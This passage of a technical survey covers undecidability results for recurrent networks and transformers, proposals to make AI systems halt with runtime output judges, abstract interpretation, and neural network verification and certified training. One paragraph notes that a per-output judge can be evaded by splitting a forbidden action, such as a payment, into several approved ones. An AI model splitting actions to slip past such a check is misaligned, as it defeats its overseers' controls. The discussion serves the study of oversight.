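A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed list of numbers after each. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a version of Rice's theorem for such networks. It follows that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. However, their definition of a recurrent network includes instructions that jump to other instructions and an unlimited supply of registers. Together these already make a general-purpose computer, and the proof uses those instructions to do the computing, so we learn little from the theorem about the neural part.

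*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) uses a narrower definition. It proves, with the same kind of base-4 encoding, that it is undecidable whether a recurrent language model with ReLUs and exact fractions gives every text the same weight as a given finite-state machine does. Fixed precision again makes such questions decidable, because a network with *D* numbers of *k* bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ states. For example, 100 numbers of 16 bits give up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

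### Transformers

A transformer can process a text of any length in one pass, so undecidability can arise without a loop. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any text. Many verification tasks can be put this way. For example, a verifier checks that a transformer accepts only texts in a given format by looking for an accepted text that breaks the format.

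The question is undecidable in an idealised model with exact numbers. The proof uses a puzzle about whether tiles can fill a triangle of some size, starting and ending with given tiles and following rules for which tiles may be side by side and which may be above one another. No algorithm solves every such puzzle. Sälzer and colleagues write a tiling as a text, row by row, and build a transformer that works out each tile's row and column from its position in the text. The transformer then compares neighbouring tiles using attention, the mechanism that lets each position retrieve information from others. It accepts exactly the texts that describe valid tilings.

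A limit on the length of the text makes the question decidable. As with the looping network, it is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Fixing the number of bits for every value also makes the question decidable, because the transformer then has too few distinct values to tell all long texts apart. If its position codes repeat at regular intervals, any very long accepted text contains stretches that can be cut without changing the verdict. A transformer that accepts any text therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search can stop there, and the question is in NEXP. With arbitrary position codes, it is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXP. The limit on bits has to include the attention computation. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) cites results showing that verification is undecidable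 for a class of transformers with limited precision everywhere else.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. In unique-hard attention, each position retrieves information from only one position. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for this problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

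This difficulty arises because a small transformer can check every step of an enormously long count. Suppose a text consists of blocks, each with a binary label and a symbol, such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#. The transformer looks up the previous block to check that the label has gone up by one. After 1111, the labels return to 0000 and a new row begins. The transformer also compares each symbol with the last one that had the same label, which is the symbol directly above it. Each row can therefore represent a Turing machine's tape one step after the row above. Labels with *n* digits give the tape 2ⁿ cells, enough for a binary counter that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps to run through all its values. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with *n*, but for *n* = 10 the shortest text it accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

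Testing could not find that text, but no deployed model could read it either, so the result for texts of limited length is more relevant to a model with a fixed context window. If the computation may grow polynomially with the size of the window, the problem is NP-complete, which is far below EXPSPACE but still impractical in the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision transformers with softmax attention can describe such texts. Most practical models use softmax, which spreads attention over many positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report that, after a decade of work on tools for feedforward networks, transformers remain largely out of reach of formal verification.

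Text generators run a transformer in a loop. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they write out intermediate steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, because its position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. An agent made from such transformers can still simulate any Turing machine if it also has simple tools and a memory that can grow. Developers who want an agent's behaviour to be decidable therefore have to limit its memory or its steps, as well as the precision of its network.

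### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building such limits into every AI system. They assume there is a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would always approve its outputs. They conclude that developers should build systems from components that are guaranteed to halt. A feedforward network is one such component, and an agent's loop becomes one if a counter forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

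They also suggest a reward that falls the longer a system runs, and describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. This guarantee is weaker than the counter's because it holds only if the system chooses whatever gives the highest reward, which training does not ensure.

Knowing that a program always halts also does not make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write as if it did. The transformers that check tilings always halt, yet no algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts any text at all. Decidability requires a single limit on the number of steps that holds for all inputs. The system can then read only a limited amount of input before it stops, so there are finitely many cases to check.

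If the input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ cases to check. Melo and colleagues call the question "decidable, though intractable". Even a message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible values. They mention 2⁸⁰ as a tractable scale, which would cover messages of only ten characters. Checking all of those would take a billion computers two weeks, at a billion messages a second each. They suggest checking the regions in which the network is linear instead of individual inputs. This can save a lot of work, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially, and because reachability is NP-complete, a shortcut that works for every network is unlikely.

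Their other proposal avoids this search by running the judge on every output while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to approve. Every output that leaves the system is therefore approved, and proving this requires no analysis of the network. This works for any model that halts, as long as the judge also halts and an approved substitute is available for every input. The drawbacks are that the system needs extra computation and sometimes returns useless answers.

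The guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier whose confidence score must lie between 0 and 1, which one line of code can check and correct. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that block harmful outputs. If the judge is a trained model, the proof still shows that the judge approves every output, but the judge may approve something harmful.

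A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. If it approves any payment of up to €100, an agent can spend €1,000 in ten payments, so the judge needs a record of earlier actions. Judging outputs that are themselves programs is harder, because the limits on general verifiers apply to the judge too. A judge that always halts and never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones.

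## Abstract interpretation: proving by over-approximating every run

Abstract interpretation is sound and always finishes, so it must sometimes fail to prove a true property. The analyser replaces the exact set of values a variable can have with a larger set that is easier to compute with.

### Concrete and abstract domains

A complete description of a program's behaviour would list all its runs. Urban and Miné explain how designers simplify this description in stages. The designers first keep only the set of states that can occur at each line, discarding their order. These sets are enough to prove that a program never divides by zero, but not that it eventually answers a request. The designers then replace each set with a simpler one that contains it.

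For a program with one integer variable *x*, the concrete domain consists of all sets of integers. One abstract domain consists of intervals such as [1, 6] and [0, ∞), plus an empty interval for lines that no run reaches. The abstraction function α turns a set into the smallest interval that contains it, so α({1, 4, 6}) = [1, 6]. The concretisation function γ turns an interval into the set of integers in it, so γ([1, 6]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Converting {1, 4, 6} to an interval and back adds 2, 3 and 5. This conversion can add values but never lose any, so *c* ⊆ γ(α(*c*)) for every set *c*.

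The analyser also needs an abstract version of each instruction, called an abstract transformer. Let *F* be the instruction's effect on a set of values. For "double *x*", *F* turns {1, 2, 3} into {2, 4, 6}. The transformer *F*# turns the interval [1, 3] into [2, 6]. A transformer is sound if, for every interval *z*,

*F*(γ(*z*)) ⊆ γ(*F*#(*z*)).

The left side is the set of results from running the instruction on every value in *z*. The interval the transformer returns must contain all of them.

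This condition is easy to violate. Suppose a transformer for "square *x*" squares only the two ends of the interval. For [−2, 3], it returns [4, 9], which leaves out the squares of 0 and 1. A sound transformer returns [0, 9]. Applying a function only to the ends of an interval can fail if the function changes direction in between.

If every transformer is sound, so is any sequence of them, because each one starts from an interval that contains all possible values. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both branches and then takes the smallest interval that contains both results.

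### Loops as fixed points

Consider a loop in which *x* starts at 0 and gains 1 as long as it is below 100. Let *S* be the set of values that *x* can have when the program is about to test whether *x* < 100. Either the program has just started and *x* is 0, or it has just added 1 to an earlier value that passed the test. Therefore

*S* = {0} ∪ {*x* + 1 : *x* ∈ *S* and *x* < 100}.

A set that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point because putting it into the right side gives back the same set. The smallest fixed point, {0, 1, …, 100}, is exactly the set of values that occur at the test. We can compute it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying the right side, which gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and so on. The same construction works for programs with many inputs and infinitely many runs.

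The analyser does this computation with intervals and can stop once the right side produces nothing outside the current interval. That interval is then an inductive invariant, like the one for the lift, though not necessarily the smallest.

The analysis of the counting loop starts with [0, 0]. Adding 1 gives [1, 1], and merging this with the starting value gives [0, 1]. The next round gives [0, 2]. At this rate, the analysis would take about 100 rounds to finish, or a billion if the limit were a billion, and it would never finish for a loop without a limit.

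The Cousots' solution is widening, which extrapolates from the rounds so far. In its simplest form, the analyser replaces any end of the interval that is still moving with infinity. The upper end has moved from 1 to 2, so [0, 2] becomes [0, ∞). The analyser then checks this guess with another round. The values that pass the test are [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and merging with the starting value gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is an invariant.

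The interval [0, ∞) is far too wide, but the check has already produced a better one, [0, 100]. Every value that occurs at the test lies in [0, ∞), so applying the right side to [0, ∞) gives an interval that still contains them all. The analyser can therefore keep [0, 100]. This refinement is called narrowing, and another round of it changes nothing. The program leaves the loop only if *x* is at least 100, and the only such value in [0, 100] is 100, so the analyser has proved that *x* is 100 at the exit.

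### Why the analysis finishes even if the program doesn't

Widening can move each of an interval's two ends to infinity only once. After widening begins, a single loop with ten variables therefore needs at most 20 rounds that change a bound, plus one to confirm that nothing else changes. The analyser can stop narrowing after any round, because every intermediate result is sound.

None of this depends on how long the program runs. If we delete the test *x* < 100, the loop runs forever, but the analyser still computes [0, ∞) and stops. It also gives the empty interval for the line after the loop, because no value leaves the loop. Under the definitions of Cousot and colleagues, an empty result means the program never returns anything, so the analyser has proved this program does not terminate.

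A non-empty result does not prove that a program terminates. The result [100, 100] for the original loop means that *if* the loop ends, *x* will be 100. The loop does end, but proving this requires a ranking function, such as 100 − *x*.

### How false alarms arise

Suppose a program sets *x* to either −1 or 1 and then divides by *x*. The smallest interval that contains both values is [−1, 1], which also contains 0, so the analyser warns about a division by zero that cannot happen. A more precise interval calculation would not help, because every interval that contains −1 and 1 also contains 0. The analyser needs a richer domain, for example one that can keep the two cases separate.

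Urban and Miné note that an interval analyser can also fail when an interval would have been enough, because small losses of precision at each step add up. If *x* lies in [0, 10], the usual transformer for subtraction computes *x* − *x* as [−10, 10], because it receives two intervals without the information that both describe the same variable.

Widening can also cause false alarms. If the counting loop tests *x* ≠ 100 instead of *x* < 100, *x* takes the same values as before. The analyser again widens to [0, ∞), but narrowing now has no effect, because the smallest interval that contains every value in [0, ∞) except 100 is still [0, ∞). If the program uses *x* to index a table with 101 entries, the analyser will warn that *x* may be too large.

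A common fix is to give the widening step a list of thresholds to try before infinity, such as the constants that appear in the program. The upper bound then jumps to 100. Removing 100 from [0, 100] leaves [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and the analysis has found the exact answer.

### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

Intervals describe each variable separately, so they lose every relationship between variables. Suppose the counting loop has a second variable *y* that also starts at 0 and grows in each round, but the loop still tests only *x*. Intervals then give no upper limit for *y*, because no test in the loop lowers *y*'s upper bound from infinity.

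The octagon domain can also record limits on the sum or difference of two variables. In two dimensions, all these limits together describe a shape with up to eight sides. If *y* increases by 1 per round, *x* − *y* = 0 is true at the start and stays true, so *y* must be 100 when *x* is. If *y* increases by 2 per round, the relationship is *y* = 2*x*, which octagons cannot express. Polyhedra can, because they allow any linear inequality between any number of variables.

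| Domain | What it can record | Result at the exit if *y* gains 1 per round | Result at the exit if *y* gains 2 per round | Time per operation with *n* variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b* | *y* ≥ 0 | *y* ≥ 0 | Proportional to *n* |
| Octagons | ±*x* ± *y* ≤ *c* | *y* = 100 | *y* ≥ 100 | Proportional to *n*³ |
| Polyhedra | Any linear inequality | *y* = 100 | *y* = 200 | Exponential in the worst case |

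Polyhedra also lack an abstraction function α. A disc has no smallest polygon around it, since cutting off a corner always gives a smaller one. Designers can work without α, because the soundness condition for transformers uses only γ.

The extra precision is wasted on unrelated variables, so designers combine fast domains with slower, more precise ones. The Astrée analyser, for example, uses more than 40 domains together.

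### The Collatz loop

The loop in the Collatz problem starts with a positive integer *n*. As long as *n* is not 1, the program halves *n* if it is even and replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, *n* goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Starting from 27, the loop takes 111 steps, and *n* reaches values as high as 9,232. Suppose the program also divides 1,000 by *n* at the start of each round, so it would crash if *n* were ever 0.

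An interval analyser can rule this out in one round, for all starting values. At the start, *n* lies in [1, ∞). The test removes 1, which leaves [2, ∞). Halving gives [1, ∞), and 3*n* + 1 gives [7, ∞). Merging these with the starting values gives [1, ∞) again, so *n* ≥ 1 is an invariant and the division is safe. The analyser also proves that if the program reaches the exit, *n* is 1 there.

The Collatz conjecture is that the program reaches 1 from every positive integer. Computers have confirmed this for all starting values up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹, but nobody had proved it in general by November 2026, when *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (Petojević and Tamura, 2026) listed the latest partial results. Terence Tao, for example, has proved that for any function *f* that tends to infinity, however slowly, almost every starting value *n*, in a precise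 sense, leads to a number below *f*(*n*). ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done with AI agents, has a proof by Lech Mazur, checked with the proof assistant Lean, that a positive fraction of starting values *n* reach 1 within 10.46 ln(*n*) steps. These results leave out some starting values, so they do not prove that the loop always ends. The proof that the division is safe still works, because it never uses the number of rounds.

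A simple analyser does worse if the program always starts from 27. If it doesn't track whether *n* is odd or even, its interval for *n* goes from [27, 27] to [13, 82] to [6, 247]. Both ends are moving, so widening sends the lower end to minus infinity and the upper end to plus infinity. The analyser can then no longer exclude 0, even though the claim is weaker and the starting value is known more precisely. Using 1 as a widening threshold solves the problem, because the lower end then stops at 1.

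The proof also assumes that *n* can grow without limit, as integers can in Python. In C, an unsigned 32-bit variable holds numbers up to 2³² − 1 and then wraps around to 0. If *n* is 1,431,655,765, which is odd, then 3*n* + 1 is 2³², so the program stores 0 and crashes in the next round. An analyser that models 32-bit arithmetic correctly would warn about the division, and this would not be a false alarm.

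### Transformers written by language models

Urban and Miné point out that users of a properly derived analyser only have to trust its concrete semantics, which describes what each instruction really does. However, designers usually prove the rest on paper, so errors in the proofs or the code can go unnoticed. The Linux kernel uses abstract interpretation to check small programs called eBPF programs before running them with kernel privileges. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites earlier work on repairing unsound transformers in that checker.

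Writing an abstract transformer takes expert effort, but a solver can often check one automatically. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) therefore had language models write transformers for activation functions, the non-linear functions inside neural networks, such as ReLU. Most of the work used the DeepPoly domain, which was designed for neural networks and bounds each neuron with two constants and two linear functions.

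The model receives a definition of the activation function, the grammar of a small language for writing transformers, and two examples. If its code is malformed, another model tries to repair it. A program called ProveSound then uses the Z3 solver either to prove the soundness condition for all abstract inputs or to find a counterexample, which is added to the next prompt.

One of the functions, HardSigmoid, is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1. Gu and colleagues knew of no earlier sound DeepPoly transformer for it. For inputs between −4 and 4, an early attempt by the model Llama 4 Maverick used the line *x*/8 + 1/2 as both the lower and the upper bound. This line is not an upper bound, because at *x* = 3 it is 0.875 and the function is 1. It is not a lower bound either, because at *x* = −3 it is 0.125 and the function is 0. A sound lower bound would be (*x* +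 3)/7, and a sound upper bound would be (*x* + 4)/7.

To guide the next attempt, the system scores each unsound transformer by how far the function strays outside its bounds at sampled points, and keeps the transformer with the lowest score. Gu and colleagues prove that if every revision lowers the score by more than a fixed amount λ, the number of revisions needed to reach a sound transformer is at most the initial score divided by λ, rounded up. In their HardSigmoid example, the score was 0.023 and λ was 0.0001, so the limit is 230. But the model isn't guaranteed to keep finding such improvements, so the system gives up after a set number of attempts. Giving up wastes some computation but doesn't let an unsound transformer through, because only ProveSound can accept a transformer.

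GPT-5 wrote a sound transformer for HardSigmoid without needing any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed much more feedback. Gu and colleagues ran each task several times and reported the best run, so their results don't show how reliably the models succeed. For functions that already had handwritten transformers, GPT-5's versions were equally precise. On one network with HardTanh, for example, either version could be used to prove, for 95% of the images the network had classified correctly, that small changes to the image could not change its answer. But sound transformers were not always precise enough to be useful. With GPT-5's transformer for HardSwish, which had no handwritten version, the same proof succeeded for only 12% of images on one network.

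Z3 could not handle GELU, ELU or Sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked the transformers for these three smooth functions by hand. Their description of the GELU transformer wrongly assumes that GELU is monotonic, and so uses its values at the two ends of the input interval as the constant bounds. GELU falls to about −0.17 near *x* = −0.75 before it rises. For inputs between −3 and 1, the stated lower bound is about −0.004, but GELU(−1) is about −0.159. If the code matches the description, the transformer is unsound, and the certificates for GELU networks, which cover between 94% and 100% of images, are not proofs.

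Language models can also help to sort false alarms from real errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents Evident, a system in which a language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the suspicious code for analysis. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, then checks whether it can rule out the reported error in the harness.

A sound analyser gives less protection here than it did for Gu and colleagues. ProveSound compares the model's work with a fixed definition of the activation function, whereas Frama-C/Eva analyses whatever program the model writes. If the harness leaves out the input that triggers a bug, the analyser can correctly prove the harness safe while the original program still has the bug. Evident therefore checks each harness against the data path in the original warning and returns it to the model if it might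 exclude the error.

The evaluation of Evident used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. Evident missed real bugs when the restrictions on the harness were loosened or when the model made the final decision. With the restrictions in place, it rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that both human reviewers and a filter based on a language model's judgement had missed.

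## Proving bounds on the outputs of a neural network

A single pass through a neural network has no loop, so abstract interpretation needs no widening and finishes after one sweep through the layers. The non-linear functions between layers make the analysis difficult. Each ReLU acts like a branch in an ordinary program, and even a modest network has thousands of them. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that octagons and polyhedra are poorly suited to such programs, so researchers have designed new abstract domains for networks.

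The methods all start from a set of inputs, usually a range for each input number, and over-approximate the possible outputs. A network with two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

*a* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *y* = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*).

The largest possible value of *y* is 2, which occurs, for example, at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. So the claims *y* ≤ 3 and *y* ≤ 2 are both true, but some of the methods cannot prove them.

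### Intervals

To find the highest value of a weighted sum, an interval analyser takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For *b*, this gives 1 − (−1) = 2. For the lowest value, it does the reverse, so *a* and *b* both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU never decreases, so the analyser can apply it to the two ends to get [0, 2] for each neuron. The sum *y* then lies in [0, 4], which proves neither claim.

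For *y* to be 4, *a* and *b* would both have to be 2. But *a* is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then *b* is 0. The two intervals don't capture this connection because each one bounds a single variable.

Such losses grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced a more precise method with intervals in some of the middle layers of a few digit-recognition networks. The final bounds hardly changed for a network described as 256×2 (width times depth), but they moved by up to 5.6 for a 256×4 network and up to 792 for a 256×6 network. All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is useless for comparing the scores of two digits.

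### Zonotopes and linear relaxations

A zonotope keeps the connection between *a* and *b* by writing every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ can serve as the first two unknowns, so *a* and *b* are exact. ReLU(*a*) is not a sum of this kind, but for *a* between −2 and 2 it always lies between the parallel lines *a*/2 and *a*/2 + 1. The analyser therefore replaces it with *a*/2 + 1/2 + *p*/2, where *p* is a new unknown that covers the gap between the lines. It does the same for *b* with another unknown, *q*. Adding the two gives

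*y* = *x*₁ + 1 + (*p* + *q*)/2,

because *x*₂ cancels out. The result lies in [−1, 3], so the zonotope proves *y* ≤ 3 but not *y* ≤ 2. Its lower bound is worse than the one from intervals, since *y* can never be negative.

Linear relaxation, the method behind DeepPoly and CROWN, also puts each ReLU between two lines, but they do not have to be parallel. Suppose the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. The upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can be λ*z* for any λ from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For the small network, the substitution gives

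*y* ≤ (*a*/2 + 1) + (*b*/2 + 1) = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

With λ = 0, the lower bound is 0, so *y* lies in [0, 3]. In deeper networks, a negative weight turns a lower line into part of an upper bound, so the choice of λ can affect both bounds. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each neuron by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks.

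No adjustment helps prove *y* ≤ 2 here, because the upper line, *z*/2 + 1, is already the lowest possible. Any line that lies on or above ReLU at both −2 and 2 is at least as high as this one everywhere between them. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, but the line allows each to output 1.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes this slack by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and computes separate bounds for the two signs. Suppose it splits on the sign of *a* first. If *a* ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and the relaxation gives *y* ≤ *b*/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this case is finished. If *a* ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs *a*, and the relaxation gives *y* ≤ *a* + *b*/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1.

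The verifier therefore splits the second case on the sign of *b*. If *b* ≥ 0, then *y* = *a* + *b* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. If *b* ≤ 0, then *y* = *a*, which is also at most 2. The three cases cover every input, which proves that *y* ≤ 2.

| Method | Range computed for *y* | Is *y* ≤ 3? | Is *y* ≤ 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | Proved | Unknown |
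| Linear relaxation | [0, 3] | Proved | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | [0, 2] | Proved | Proved |

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Splitting ends, at the latest, when every neuron is fixed as on or off, and the verifier can then find the exact maximum. If the claim were *y* ≤ 1.9, the search would reach a case with a maximum of 2 and return an input that produces it. Smooth activation functions such as GELU never become linear, so splitting tightens the bounds but may never prove a claim that is only just true.

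The number of cases can double with each split, as the problem's NP-completeness suggests. A neuron whose bounds are both positive or both negative needs no split, so good bounds greatly reduce the number of cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN also avoids solving a separate linear program for each case. For example, in the case *a* ≥ 0, it can add β*a* to an upper bound on *y* for any β ≥ 0 and the bound stays valid, so it looks for the β that lowers the bound most. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of cases at once.

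Memory then becomes a limit. In one of their tests, the weights of a single wide layer took up about 4 gigabytes, but computing CROWN bounds for 2,048 inputs at once needed almost 27. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes, which the verifier stores for each neuron, use most of the memory.

### What a specification can say

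These methods prove inequalities about numbers, so a specification must be written as inequalities. A specification for a network that steers a vehicle might require the steering angle to stay between −30 and 30 degrees for all sensor readings in a given range. The verifier can check this directly from the output bounds.

A classifier gives each label a score and chooses the highest, so its specifications concern the order of the outputs. To prove that the classifier always chooses label *c*, the verifier shows that the score of *c* minus the score of each other label is always positive. It should bound each difference directly instead of bounding the two scores separately. For example, if the scores are *x* + 5 and *x* + 4, with *x* between −1 and 1, their ranges [4, 6] and [3, 5] overlap, but the difference is always 1.

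Local robustness is this condition applied to all inputs close to one example, such as a correctly classified photograph. If each colour value may change by at most 2 on the usual 0–255 scale, the specification for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image covers up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, digital images. Singh and colleagues also describe specifications for rotated images and for monotonicity, such as requiring that a higher income never lowers a credit score. A verifier can prove monotonicity by bounding the network's derivative instead of its output.

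"The image shows a pedestrian" is not a condition of this kind. As Bollig points out about pictures of dogs and cats, anyone who could write down the exact condition would probably not need a neural network. A proof of local robustness avoids the need for such a condition by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. It covers slightly altered copies of that photograph, but not photographs of a different pedestrian or of the same one from another angle.

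When a network's inputs are quantities such as speed and distance, a specification can cover all normal operating conditions, because an engineer can state what should happen at each speed. An engineer can't do this for individual pixel values, so vision specifications are mostly local, meaning that they cover only inputs close to a particular image. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which even robustly trained models could have provably safe regions spanning only a few pixels.

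Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post may provably make the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. When the network is in use, the verifier can prove that the label for a new image is stable, but nobody has yet checked that the label is right.

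### Training a network to be easier to verify

A network can resist known attacks and still be very hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm looks for harmful changes to each training image and the network learns from the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network trained this way classified 72% of the test images correctly under attack. But the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten, so most of the network's apparent robustness was neither proved nor refuted.

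Certified training includes the verifier's calculation in the training. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to improve these worst-case scores. This favours networks whose intervals stay narrow, which are the ones a verifier can handle.

The intervals are too wide, so training also penalises behaviour that can't occur. For example, it would treat the two-neuron network as if *y* could reach 4. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds, but training with them gives worse results than training with intervals. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and others, who found that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

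Most recent methods instead combine the interval calculation with adversarial training, using a weighting factor to set the balance. The combined objective is not a sound bound on the worst case, but it doesn't need to be, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues trained each new network partly on interval bounds and partly to imitate an adversarially trained network of the same design. They trained the new network to give the same answers on attacked images as the other network gives on the originals.

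| Images | Largest change to each colour or brightness value | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network | Accuracy after certified training | Certified accuracy after certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 of the full range | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 of the full range | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
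| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Making robustness provable barely lowers accuracy on handwritten digits, but it lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the larger changes. The loss compared with ordinary training is probably greater, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too. The benefit is that few cases remain undecided. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller changes, the new network withstood the attacks on 68.4% of the images, and the verifier proved robustness for 65.1%.

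Progress has been slower than the literature suggests. *CTBENCH* (2024) retested earlier methods under equal conditions and found that much of the newer methods' claimed advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared the full range of trade-offs each method offers between ordinary and certified accuracy. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it found only marginal improvements since interval training began. For smaller changes, the newer methods were clearly better, by a wider margin than earlier comparisons had shown.

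Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. They did the same in their main comparison, then repeated part of it using separate images to choose the settings. The results were always worse, so published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Certified training also seems to change what the proofs depend on. Singh and colleagues describe a method that extracts the most important parts of a robustness proof and shows which image features they correspond to. For ordinarily trained networks, these were often features a person would consider irrelevant. Proofs for networks with certified training left out such features, but also some meaningful ones.

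### Transformers

Singh and colleagues report that specialised domains can handle networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers. Transformers are harder to verify, even at much smaller sizes, mainly because of attention. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. It then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, so changing one score changes all the weights.

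The first difficulty is bounding a product, such as *qk* where *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1. Since (*q* + 1)(1 − *k*) cannot be negative, expanding it gives *qk* ≤ *q* − *k* + 1. By the same reasoning, *qk* ≤ *k* − *q* + 1. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1, which the second bound matches exactly, while the first gives 3. At *q* = −1 and *k* = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier verifier always used the first kind of bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two in adjustable proportions, which is sound because any weighted average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound.

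They tested this on transformers with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The specification allowed changes to one word. For six-layer models, the new method could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could. On one set of reviews, it took an average of 16 minutes per problem, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier verifier.

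These proofs may cover little real text. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the specification allows those numbers to vary slightly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted region may contain few meaningful words. If a synonym lies outside it, the proof does not cover replacing the word with that synonym. They suggest combining their verifier with existing methods that build the region around meaningful alternatives.

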